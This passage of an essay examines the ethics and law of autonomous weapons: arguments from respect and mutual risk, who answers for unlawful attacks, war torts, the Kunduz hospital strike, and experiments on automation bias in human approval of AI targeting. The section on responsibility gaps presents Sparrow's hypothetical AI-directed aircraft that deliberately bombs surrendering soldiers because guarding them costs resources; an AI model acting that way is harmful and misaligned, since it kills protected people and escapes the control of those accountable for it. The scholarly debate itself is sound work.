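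The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen starts from the victim's experience, using evidence about drone killings in Yemen to argue that people suffer more when machines are hunting them. Heller replies that people flew those drones, so the evidence cannot show that autonomy makes the fear worse. Someone under a falling bomb cannot know what selected the target. He adds that some people might prefer a machine, since a human killer could have shown pity and chose not to, or might be acting out of racial hatred. Heller's reply answers Ulgen well but does not refute Sparrow, because an act can be disrespectful even if the victim never learns of it.

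### Mutual risk

Soldiers may kill people who have done nothing criminal, and an older argument explains this by the danger both sides share. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides are moral equals, whichever side is in the right, and may kill each other because each threatens the other. In a passage in Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015), the legal scholar Paul Kahn writes that it is, figuratively, "the willingness to die that creates the license to kill".

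Kahn argues in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that if one side can kill without being in danger, the usual justification for killing enemy soldiers no longer applies, and the fighting must become a kind of policing, with different rules on the use of force. Police officers may not shoot a man just because he belongs to a hostile group. He must normally pose a threat, and they should arrest him if they can. Simpson (2015) applies the argument to a superpower with technologically enhanced soldiers and a weaker enemy that cannot threaten them. An army that fought with autonomous weapons and kept all its people out of reach would be in the superpower's position.

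Heller thinks the demand for risk belongs to an age of face-to-face combat. Bombers, snipers and long-range missiles all exist to protect the people who use them. He also cites the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that it is wrong to order someone to take an unnecessary lethal risk. An army that exposed its troops to more danger for the sake of fairness would get some of them killed, including some who never chose to fight.

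Schwarz and Renic reply to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that few if any critics say a killer must risk his own life. Kahn's argument does not depend on that claim, since he can accept that armies should protect their soldiers and still hold that an army in no danger must follow stricter rules about whom it kills.

A better objection is that posing a threat is not enough to make someone liable to be killed. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* describes a villain who attacks you without excuse, so that you must use force to save your life. You now threaten him, but that does not entitle him to kill you in self-defence. By the same reasoning, a soldier who resists an invasion threatens the invaders without giving them a right to kill him. If permission to kill depends on more than mutual danger, it may remain when the danger is no longer mutual.

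Mutual risk does little to distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons. A remotely piloted drone protects its operator just as well, as Sparrow acknowledges, and an army may use autonomous weapons while many of its soldiers remain in danger. Kahn's argument applies to one-sided wars, whether or not a person selects each target.

### Whether the weapon decides anything

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a person must decide afresh each time an army uses lethal force. He thought a machine "without morality or mortality" could not do justice to the decision. Heller replies that these critics treat the weapon as a kind of person. In his view, it decides nothing and only carries out a rule that people wrote, such as to fire if the camera image matches a stored image with a probability above 95%, and otherwise to keep searching. The decision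 to kill was made by the people who determined what the weapon would attack. If so, no machine has failed to respect anyone, and the relationship that Sparrow wants can exist between those people and the target.

The ICRC makes a version of the objection that does not treat the weapon as a person. It says a commander should intend a specific attack, for instance on this armoured vehicle, at that street corner, now. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon knows only that it will attack vehicles of a certain type, somewhere in an area, within the next minutes or hours.

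Heller answers that armies have long attacked this way. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, searches for any submarine within its range. The Cold War CAPTOR mine released a torpedo when it detected a Soviet submarine. Soldiers also fire into places where they suspect an enemy is hiding, to make him move or shoot back. In each case the attackers intend to hit whatever military target is there, without knowing which one it will be.

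Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves make the same comparison in a reply to Sparrow with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016). They argue that there is no real moral difference between autonomous weapons and weapons that armies already accept. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably has no idea who is there. If this is compatible with respect, launching an autonomous weapon should be too. Otherwise, consistency seems to require a ban on cruise missiles and long-range artillery, and they fear that the resulting return to close combat would make war far deadlier.

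Brand disputes the last step, citing a United Nations study that attributes the decline in war's deadliness to smaller wars and better medical care rather than to long-range artillery. This may ease fears about the effects of a wider ban, but it does not explain why artillery should be treated differently from autonomous weapons. He also says that a ban on autonomous weapons could be justified even if other weapons break the same moral law, which is true but concedes much of the comparison. Sparrow's answer is more consistent, because he thinks convention can accept artillery and reject killer robots. He also notes that the comparison may make people more uneasy about the older weapons. Many states have already banned anti-personnel mines, which kill whoever steps on them.

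Schwarz and Renic say that Heller has misunderstood what critics mean by a decision. They object that a machine takes over a task that used to depend on human judgement, and that writing a rule beforehand is not the same as deciding to kill someone in the moment. They do not claim that the machine decides as a person does. They also reject the comparison with the torpedo and the mine, because the weapons that worry them would identify targets by a much broader set of criteria and act with far more autonomy. A soldier who fires at a suspected position may not know who is there, but he understands what it means to kill a person.

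That reply saves part of Heyns's objection. Heller is right that somebody decided, but the person who wrote the rule may have known almost nothing about the people it would kill. This matters more when the weapon is on what Sparrow calls a long leash than when it is on a tight one. A commander who keeps the leash tight has still made a decision about the people he expects the weapon to find, while one who lets it out has only approved a description of people and left events to determine who fits it. Respect for the enemy is therefore a stronger argument for keeping the leash tight than for banning every autonomous weapon.

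### Whether fewer deaths matter more

Jenkins and Purves also argue that saving lives can be a form of respect. Suppose an army could permissibly send soldiers on a mission, but expects an autonomous weapon to kill fewer civilians. It would be odd to say that the army respects those civilians more by sending the soldiers, who are more likely to kill them. Heller goes further and argues that the legal duty to take care to spare civilians would require the army to use the weapon.

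Sparrow grants that a weapon that killed fewer civilians would have a strong case, but he denies that doing better than soldiers is enough. If troops typically kill three civilians for every ten enemy fighters, a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two has not acted well just because he killed fewer, since each of the two had a right to life. Sparrow also rejects the argument that civilians might prefer robots to soldiers. An attacking army that offers them this choice is threatening them either way, so their preference is not free consent. These arguments show that being less bad does not make an attack right, but civilians who will be attacked anyway still have good reason to prefer the safer weapon.

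Brand replies that most unlawful deaths result from military strategy rather than from soldiers acting on their own, so armies could reduce them without autonomous weapons. Fewer people would then die because of a ban, but some still might. If a better strategy cut civilian deaths in a war from 1,000 to 600, and autonomous weapons would cut the remainder by 10%, a ban would lead to the loss of 60 lives. Brand accepts that the objection deserves more discussion, and he has some sympathy with people who would put those lives first.

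Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, tries to refute the argument from respect by imagining a war in which nobody dies. Two countries agree to send only machines into an area without civilians and to accept the result, as if champions were fighting a duel on their behalf. Madock says this must be permissible, but Sparrow's account would forbid it because the machines cannot respect their opponents. Madock concludes that Sparrow's account is wrong, and suggests in a footnote that the same reasoning defeats Brand's stronger version.

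Madock's case does not work, because Sparrow asks for respect towards human enemies and Madock has removed them. A robot that destroys another robot disrespects nobody. Brand's argument also concerns relations between machines and people. The case would test these arguments only if it included people on the battlefield. If soldiers would kill 1,000 people there and machines would kill ten, a defender of an absolute ban must prefer the outcome with 1,000 deaths. Madock does not call for armies to deploy autonomous weapons, and thinks philosophers have yet to identify what makes deploying them wrong.

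In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller puts a similar choice to Schwarz and Renic. If they are predicting that machines will always comply with the law less well than soldiers do, they should change their minds if the prediction proves wrong. If they instead refuse to compare the two, they must oppose autonomous weapons even when these would save lives. Heller himself holds that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He says he will join the campaign against autonomous weapons if they never reach that standard.

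Heller is right that Schwarz and Renic move between a moral objection and a technical one. They say that comparing people with machines by technical standards misses what matters morally, but they also spend much of their reply on poor training data and unreliable computer vision. Better technology could fix those technical problems but could not resolve the moral objection.

Heller is less fair when he asks them to explain how a soldier's understanding of death makes war less violent. Someone who thinks that killing without this understanding is wrong in itself need not claim that it leads to more killing. Heller also says that his position, unlike theirs, is falsifiable. His prediction about how well machines will perform is falsifiable, but no battlefield result could show whether casualties are all that matters or whether respect matters more.

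### Which premises carry the dispute

The case for requiring a human decision rests mainly on two premises. The first is that an autonomous weapon replaces the soldier rather than serving as his tool. Without it, Brand's and Asaro's arguments fail, and Sparrow has to rely on convention. The second is that respect for the person attacked can outweigh lives saved. Someone who accepts only the first premise can regret killing by machine but still permit it whenever it prevents enough deaths. Banning autonomous weapons however accurate they are requires holding that respect outweighs any number of lives saved, and few people would keep to that if a human decision meant 1,000 deaths instead of ten.

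A less absolute view treats weapons differently according to what they attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* combines arguments from duty and from consequences. It would allow full autonomy in some defensive systems that attack objects, but restrict it in lethal ones. A system that shoots down incoming missiles attacks no people, so the question of respect for an enemy does not arise. A weapon that hunts tanks is harder to classify, because it aims at a machine but will usually kill the crew inside.

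## Who can be held responsible for an unlawful attack

Respect for an enemy may also require that somebody answer for his death. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a hospital as a barracks and bombs it, the survivors can seek accountability from the state, the person who launched the weapon, his commander or the manufacturer, or through the army's disciplinary system. Each route requires different proof, and automation complicates some routes more than others.

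| Route | What someone must prove | Where a machine can break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reparation by the state | The state's forces carried out the attack, and it broke international law | The state may argue that an unforeseeable fault is not a violation |
| Prosecution of the attacker | A person carried out or ordered the attack with a guilty state of mind | Nobody may have expected the weapon to attack a hospital |
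| Prosecution of the commander | A subordinate committed a crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish | A machine cannot commit a crime |
| Military discipline | A soldier disobeyed an order or was careless | Everyone may have followed the approved procedure |
| Claim against the manufacturer | A defect or the maker's carelessness caused the harm | The weapon may have learned the behaviour after delivery |

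### What the state owes

A state that breaks international law must make full reparation, even if no particular person is proven guilty. It can restore what it destroyed, pay compensation, or give what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an apology. Crootof (2016) argues in *War Torts* that a state is responsible whether lawyers compare an autonomous weapon to a rifle or to a soldier, because it answers for what it does with either.

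The claimant must still show a violation. A state owes nothing for civilian deaths in a lawful attack, and after a malfunction it may insist that its officers took every feasible precaution and so broke no rule. Crootof proposes holding the state responsible for the weapon's act even then, but she acknowledges that states often refuse to accept responsibility for such incidents.

Finding a court is also hard. Victims cannot normally sue a foreign state in their own country's courts because states have immunity there, as the Nuhanovic Foundation explains. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that consent. In 2016, according to Crootof, 72 of the 193 members of the United Nations had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, not including China, France, Russia or the United States.

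An American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system labelled the airliner a fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction but agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the navy did not publicly punish anyone.

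### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. An officer who wants to destroy a hospital acts with intent. If he is aiming at a depot next door but is practically certain that his weapon will hit the hospital, he acts with knowledge. He is reckless if he recognises a real chance that his target is a hospital and attacks anyway. He is merely negligent if the possibility never occurs to him, although a careful officer would have thought of it.

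Courts disagree about what state of mind makes someone guilty of an unlawful attack. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge. In *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan conclude that the statute excludes recklessness. An officer who attacked a hospital because he honestly believed it was a barracks would therefore have a defence at the ICC, however unreasonable his belief. But Hathaway and Khan also show that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted people on a lower standard. In the case of Stanislav Galić, it held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully". Hathaway and Khan think the ICC's standard is stricter because it is a court of last resort, and that national courts may still prosecute recklessness.

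Jens Ohlin, another legal scholar, sees a danger in stretching "intent" to cover recklessness. A commander who lawfully attacks a depot may know that three civilians will die. If accepting a risk to civilians counted as intentionally attacking them, he would be a war criminal even though the law permits the attack. Ohlin would create a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that lawful incidental deaths are a different issue. The difference is in what the officer is reckless about. The commander knows that the depot is a lawful target, but an officer who bombs a building without caring whether it is a hospital does not know whether his target is lawful.

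These rules already cover many crimes involving autonomous weapons. Prosecutors could charge someone who programmed a weapon to kill civilians, or who recklessly released one in a city knowing that it could not recognise civilians. They need only one guilty person, who may not be the one who launched the weapon. Heller imagines a weapon that kills a group of policemen because it cannot distinguish their uniforms from military ones. The programmer who tested it knew of this limitation, but the officer who activated it did not. A court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime, even though the officer has committed none.

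Responsibility is difficult to assign when nobody knew that the weapon would carry out an unlawful attack. If the engineers tested it properly and the officer used it as instructed, but it still bombed a hospital, no one had the state of mind that a war crime requires.

### Why commanders may escape

A commander can be guilty of a crime that he did not order or want. Prosecutors must show that a subordinate committed the crime, that the commander had effective control over the subordinate and knew or had reason to know about the crime, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. At the ICC, prosecutors can meet the knowledge requirement by showing that a military commander should have known about the crime, a standard close to negligence.

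Command responsibility punishes commanders who let their subordinates commit crimes or get away with them, so it depends on somebody else's guilt and may not solve the problem of intent. If a drone bombs a hospital because of a fault that nobody foresaw, its operator has committed no crime, and neither has the drone, since it has no guilty mind. The commander therefore had no crime to prevent or punish. A commander who sent the drone out knowing that it might do this could still be guilty in his own right.

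When an operator commits a crime with an autonomous weapon, his commander is liable in the usual way. Prosecutors do not have to name the operator. Heller cites the case of Naser Orić, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it was enough to show that the culprits belonged to a unit under the commander's control.

It may be harder to prove that the commander had reason to know. The tribunal required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Crootof takes up a question from Human Rights Watch about whether one drone's attack on an ambulance would put its commander on notice about that drone alone or about every drone of the same model. The sensible answer is every drone that runs the same software.

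Lawmakers could make negligence a war crime, and there is some precedent. In 1921 a German court in Leipzig convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence. He had passed on an order to kill wounded enemies, wrongly believing that it came from his superior. Crootof opposes a general crime of this kind because fatal accidents are so common in war that it would make nearly every commander a criminal, and prosecutors would then seem to be choosing their cases for political reasons. Her objection is weaker when a commander keeps using a weapon after repeated reports that it attacks civilians, but that commander is probably reckless rather than just negligent.

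### Discipline and claims against manufacturers

Armies can punish carelessness without calling it a war crime. American military law makes it an offence to cause a death through culpable negligence, and commanders can impose lesser penalties, such as a reprimand, without a trial. But an army must first find that a soldier failed in some duty. An operator who used the approved software and completed every check may have done nothing punishable, even if the checks were useless. The fault may lie with whoever wrote the procedure, perhaps years earlier and in a different department.

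Victims might instead sue the company that made the weapon. A European directive of 1985 made producers liable for defective products even if they had not been careless. But a weapon that learns from its surroundings may develop behaviour its producer could not have foreseen, as the law blog Rethinking SLIC points out. The victims would also have to find out what went wrong, and both the company and the army would have reasons to keep the software and test results secret. The company might also argue that the army had used the weapon in conditions it was not designed for.

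### Sparrow's argument that nobody is to blame

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that sufficiently autonomous weapons would routinely create such gaps. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not mistaken them for fighters, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

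*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) describes Sparrow's reasoning as a trilemma. The programmers built the machine to learn from experience, so they could neither predict nor control its decision. The officer who launched it never ordered the killing, and an officer is not normally to blame when a subordinate disobeys him. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer or have desires to frustrate. But a machine capable of that would probably also be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would save nothing of moral value.

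Sparrow adds that war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for each death. The dead person's relatives are entitled to know who that person is and why they acted. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that would typically leave nobody to blame, and he concludes that armies should not use them.

His argument concerns machines that act for reasons of their own, a much stronger kind of autonomy than the Pentagon's definition requires. He says a missile that merely steers itself towards a target raises no new moral question. He also accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement because it slows the weapon down.

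### Whether accepting a known risk is enough

Simpson and Müller reply that whoever deploys a partly autonomous agent is responsible for what it does. Their example is Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. The children may have been too young to be fully responsible for the people they killed, but Kony and his adult lieutenants were plainly responsible. Someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets him drive off alone is likewise responsible if he crashes. On this view, the officers and politicians who deploy a weapon they cannot fully predict are responsible for its killings. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible.

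Sparrow anticipated this answer. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes him as saying that an army can insist on blaming the officer, but that it will then sometimes hold officers "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Kony is also a convenient example, because he wanted unjust killings, whereas an officer who launches a well-tested weapon wants to avoid them.

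Suppose that tests show a weapon mistakes a civilian building for a military one in one attack out of 10,000. An officer who launches it once takes a very small risk and is hardly reckless. The officials who approve it for 20,000 attacks should expect about two such mistakes, and the chance of at least one is 86%. They know that civilians will probably die, though not where or when. But they may have approved the weapon because soldiers would make the same mistake five times as often. They owe the victims an explanation and perhaps compensation, but it would be strange to convict them of attacking a civilian building.

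Simpson and Müller separate responsibility from blame. A company that sells a malaria drug knows that a few patients will suffer hallucinations. It is responsible for that harm, but may not be to blame if hallucinations are rare and the drug is worth having. They think regulators should likewise decide how reliable an autonomous weapon must be. The comparison fits weapons less well, because patients take the drug for their own benefit, while civilians near a target have not agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from it. Simpson and Müller therefore think the main moral question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly.

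Their reply refutes Sparrow's claim that nobody would be responsible. But his point about punishment still holds, because a person can knowingly accept a reasonable risk and not deserve prison if the harm occurs.

### Heller and Bo on mistakes that go unpunished

Heller accepts that some killings by autonomous weapons will go unpunished, but says the same is already true of some killings by soldiers. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and hits a house, the crew that fired it has committed no crime. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank has not committed one either, even if he was grossly careless. Heller argues that critics must therefore show that autonomous weapons would produce more of these unpunished mistakes than soldiers do. He also expects autonomous weapons to make some investigations easier, because a weapon's records may show who gave it which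 instructions. After a weapon had unexpectedly attacked civilians once, its operator could no longer plead ignorance.

Whether autonomous weapons widen the accountability gap depends on whether one counts unpunished attacks or convictions. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 100 attacks and prosecutors can prove recklessness in ten, which leaves 90 unpunished. Suppose autonomous weapons would wrongly kill civilians in only 50 attacks, but prosecutors could not convict anyone for them. By Heller's test, the gap shrinks from 90 to 50, and civilians are safer. But convictions fall from ten to none, so people who deploy the weapons have little reason to fear a trial.

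The legal scholar Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. Most armies combine people with software, so human and machine errors are linked. For example, a worker may label training images badly, the software then misidentifies a building, an analyst trusts the result and a commander approves the strike. Counting this as either a human or a machine error would hide how it happened. Following another scholar, Bo calls some human errors "forced" because earlier design choices made them inevitable. She adds that there are few statistics on how often people misidentify targets, so nobody has a reliable human error rate to compare with a machine's.

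Bo also rejects the idea that unpunished mistakes are an unavoidable part of war. Even without AI, she notes, targeting is divided among so many people that each can blame another. A planner can say his commander pressed him for a low casualty estimate, while the commander can say he relied on the planner's figures. Software adds programmers, testers and data workers to the list.

Bo thinks criminal law will have to adapt. Courts may have to decide who launched an attack when a machine chose the target. Prosecutors may need to charge people with failing to supervise a system rather than with attacking civilians, and to show which risks those people could have foreseen. If the software's workings are opaque, prosecutors may be unable to prove what caused the attack. Bo knew of no war crimes prosecution over AI targeting when she wrote. She fears that courts will blame the nearest operator,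 as investigators of some air crashes blamed pilots although automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

In his rejoinder, Heller defends comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers. He says some armies will use the weapons as direct replacements for soldiers, and that psychologists have studied human error well enough to estimate how soldiers perform. He agrees that Bo is right to ask how people and machines work together, but calls this an empirical question. If the software's advice is more accurate than a soldier's own judgement, a soldier who follows it will harm fewer civilians, and one who distrusts it may harm more.

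This answer concerns how many civilians die and does not address Bo's proposals for criminal law. Heller's comparison is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons solely because their mistakes would go unpunished, but careless soldiers escaping punishment is no reason to let careless designers escape it too.

### Who answered for the Kunduz hospital

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 staff and patients and injuring dozens more. People chose this target, so the case shows how much accountability armies provide when no autonomous weapon is involved.

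The US military's investigation found a combination of human errors and equipment failures, and concluded that neither the gunship's crew nor the special forces directing it from the ground knew they were attacking a hospital. Hathaway and Khan recount that the military took administrative action against 16 service members but charged nobody with a crime. According to a summary of the investigation, the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. President Barack Obama phoned MSF's international president, Joanne Liu, to apologise, and the Pentagon said it would compensate the families. Liu said it was unacceptable to brush the killings aside as a mistake.

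Not everyone accepted the military's view of the law. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the absence of criminal charges "inexplicable" and pointed to earlier prosecutions for recklessness and negligence. Alex Whiting, a specialist in war crimes law, thought a prosecutor using the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard would ask whether anyone had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a protected building. In his view, the clearest case would be a commander who had time to think but did not care whether his target was civilian. Even if nobody knew about the hospital, as the military said, someone may have suspected it was there.

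Kunduz supports Heller's claim that an attack can kill many civilians without leading to a trial, even when people make every decision. It also supports Bo, because many people's errors and faulty equipment together caused the attack. Human control still accomplished something, since the military identified 16 people whose conduct it thought deserved a sanction. Investigators could ask each of them what they had seen and why they had acted. If software had misidentified the hospital, investigators might have had fewer people to question.

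Hathaway and Khan found that such errors were much more common than the military generally acknowledged. They studied its confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in its campaigns against terrorist groups. Units sometimes investigated themselves, as after a 2019 strike in Syria that killed dozens of women and children. Criminal cases each deal with one incident, so criminal law is poorly suited to addressing a pattern of errors. Hathaway and Khan expect that prosecuting more individuals would do little to prevent errors caused by a faulty system, and they would put more weight on the state's duty to correct it.

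### Making states pay for "war torts"

In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. A driver who injures someone may have to pay even if he has committed no crime. In 2016, Crootof proposed applying the same distinction to war. A state would pay for a serious violation as a war tort, while any individual guilty of a serious violation would still go to prison for a war crime. The same attack could be both a war tort and a war crime.

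Crootof recommends strict liability for autonomous weapons, under which a state pays for the harm even if everyone took proper care. The state could reduce its payment only by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. Under a negligence rule, victims would bear the cost of any accident that was nobody's fault. They would also have to prove who had been careless in designing, testing or using the weapon, which she thinks would be nearly impossible.

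Strict liability should also affect how often states use these weapons. Suppose a weapon wrongly kills ten civilians a year and the state must pay $500,000 for each. If a safety check costing $1 million a year would prevent four of those deaths, the state would save $2 million in compensation, so it has a financial reason to add the check. But if the weapon saves the army $50 million a year, the state may pay the remaining $3 million in compensation and keep using it. Crootof herself quotes the observation that tort law "prices, while criminal law prohibits". Compensation is therefore a poor substitute for prosecution when somebody acted recklessly.

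Crootof suggests a treaty and perhaps a special tribunal. Victims rarely have the money to sue a foreign government, and their own government may have political reasons not to, so independent representatives could bring claims for them. States with many autonomous weapons would have the most to lose by joining. Crootof thinks they might still accept a duty to pay if it didn't imply that they had committed a crime. The United States offered money soon after it shot down an Iranian airliner, but rejected Iran's description of the attack as a criminal act.

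If strict liability applied only to autonomous weapons, a state could avoid it by having a soldier press a button, or by using an older weapon that kills more civilians. Crootof (2022), in a later article also called *War Torts*, proposes removing this incentive by making states pay for civilian harm from any act in armed conflict, including lawful attacks. That would help many more victims, but it would cost states far more, so they would be less likely to agree to it.

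### What victims and enemies learn from the response

A state can pay for medical treatment, a new house or the upbringing of orphaned children without waiting for a trial. The American military often makes condolence payments for such needs, but it does so voluntarily and, as the Nuhanovic Foundation notes, without admitting legal or moral responsibility. A family may therefore receive money without learning why the attack happened or hearing anyone accept that it was wrong.

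Acknowledgement can give them both. It is worth more if the state explains how the error occurred, since the family learns almost nothing from a bare statement that the strike was a tragic mistake. Punishment adds a public judgement that a person did wrong and had a choice, but it may leave the family as poor as before. If the attack was a blameless accident, punishing someone would be unjust, however much the victims wanted it.

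After an unlawful attack, the enemy needs to know whether to expect more. Compensation is weak evidence that the attacks will stop, since a rich government could bomb a hospital on purpose and pay the survivors. Technical records or a grounded drone fleet can be stronger evidence. So can a court martial, but only if the army punishes the people who made the relevant choices. If the army imprisons an operator but keeps using the software that misidentified a hospital, the enemy has little reason to expect fewer attacks.

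## When human approval stops being a real decision

Armies that use targeting software usually answer worries about accountability by pointing to a person who approves each attack the software proposes. Human approval gives investigators someone to question and the enemy a human choice to interpret, but only if the person could have chosen otherwise. An officer who has a few seconds to decide, a long list to get through and no evidence except the software's output is formally in charge but has almost no discretion.

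### How an approver loses the choice

Time is the most obvious constraint. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then ran the US agency in charge of Maven, as saying that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people split these decisions and worked without breaks, each would have 72 seconds to review each one. Twenty is a realistic number, since one American unit at Fort Bragg has used Maven to do work with 20 people that took about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

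A long list is also hard to review because most of it is right. If 98% of proposals are correct, a reviewer will approve about 50 for every mistake there is to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people miss more errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As the software improves, its remaining mistakes may therefore become harder to spot.

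Giving people more time to approve an attack doesn't help if they have no way to check the information they are given. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical fighter pilot supervising drones that send him a list of targets, including a mislabeled civilian aircraft. The pilot might miss the error because he is rushed, but if he can see only the label, he could study it for an hour and still approve the attack.

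Approvers also have reasons to agree. Rejecting a proposal requires an explanation and causes delay, and if a man they spared attacks the next day, their superiors will question them about it. Procedures can add to the pressure. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air defence batteries contributed to three deaths. The batteries' identification systems failed, and the units' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues point out that when an army's procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy deserves, the mistake is the fault of senior officers and not a result of the operator's psychology.

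Loss of skill is the slowest of these problems to develop and has the weakest evidence. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, mentions in passing that people who rely on AI may become worse at solving problems independently, but the research he draws on concerns civilian tasks. Targeting staff could plausibly be affected too. An analyst who never builds a target file from raw intelligence gets little practice at noticing what a file leaves out. An army that has cut its targeting staff from 2,000 people to 20 would also have few experienced analysts to take over if the software failed.

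### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead someone to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation that they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. Among people with the least background in AI, 20% switched after advice from the algorithm. The rate peaked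 at 25% among people who knew a little, and fell to 16% among those who knew most.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern fits that conclusion, but the differences are modest, and switching was not always a mistake because some of the advice was good. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. More worryingly, they paid little attention to how reliable the help was. Telling them that the algorithm had been extensively tested, rather than that it was still being tested, raised switching by less than two percentage points.

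Soldiers may be better than the public at resisting wrong advice. In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the algorithm was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the algorithm was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the study's statistical model. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or machine, was well tested.

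Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI and were already much better at the task, averaging 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for both, but they had surveyed the public three years before the cadets. The cadets were also taking a 12-minute survey, in conditions very different from those officers face in the third week of a bombing campaign.

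Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion the much more common error. I would be cautious about basing training on this figure, because the number of trials suggests that it includes cases where the algorithm agreed with the participant's first answer. Some participants counted as rejecting the advice may therefore have had no reason to change their answer.

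Civilians in another experiment deferred far more. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. They then heard a robot's opinion and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it had warned participants it could be wrong.

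When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people). Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. The robot contradicted participants at random, and because they were right more often than not, it was usually wrong when it disagreed. Its appearance made little difference. Even a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box changed about 65% of identifications.

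Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real targeting, and their participants did not have to be soldiers, but the contrast with West Point is still useful. In the easier rounds, the cadets could check the aircraft's features, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's assessment. Training may explain part of the gap between the two results, but access to evidence probably explains much of it.

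People may not be more careful when lives depend on their decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment outside the military, participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer more to wrong advice from an AI.

Advice can also influence moral judgements, which have no correct answer to check against. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, in almost the same proportion for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no comparison group that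 reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the result suggests a commander's view of how many civilian deaths are excessive could depend on which consideration an adviser raised last, and software can present the same consideration in every case.

### Lavender in Gaza

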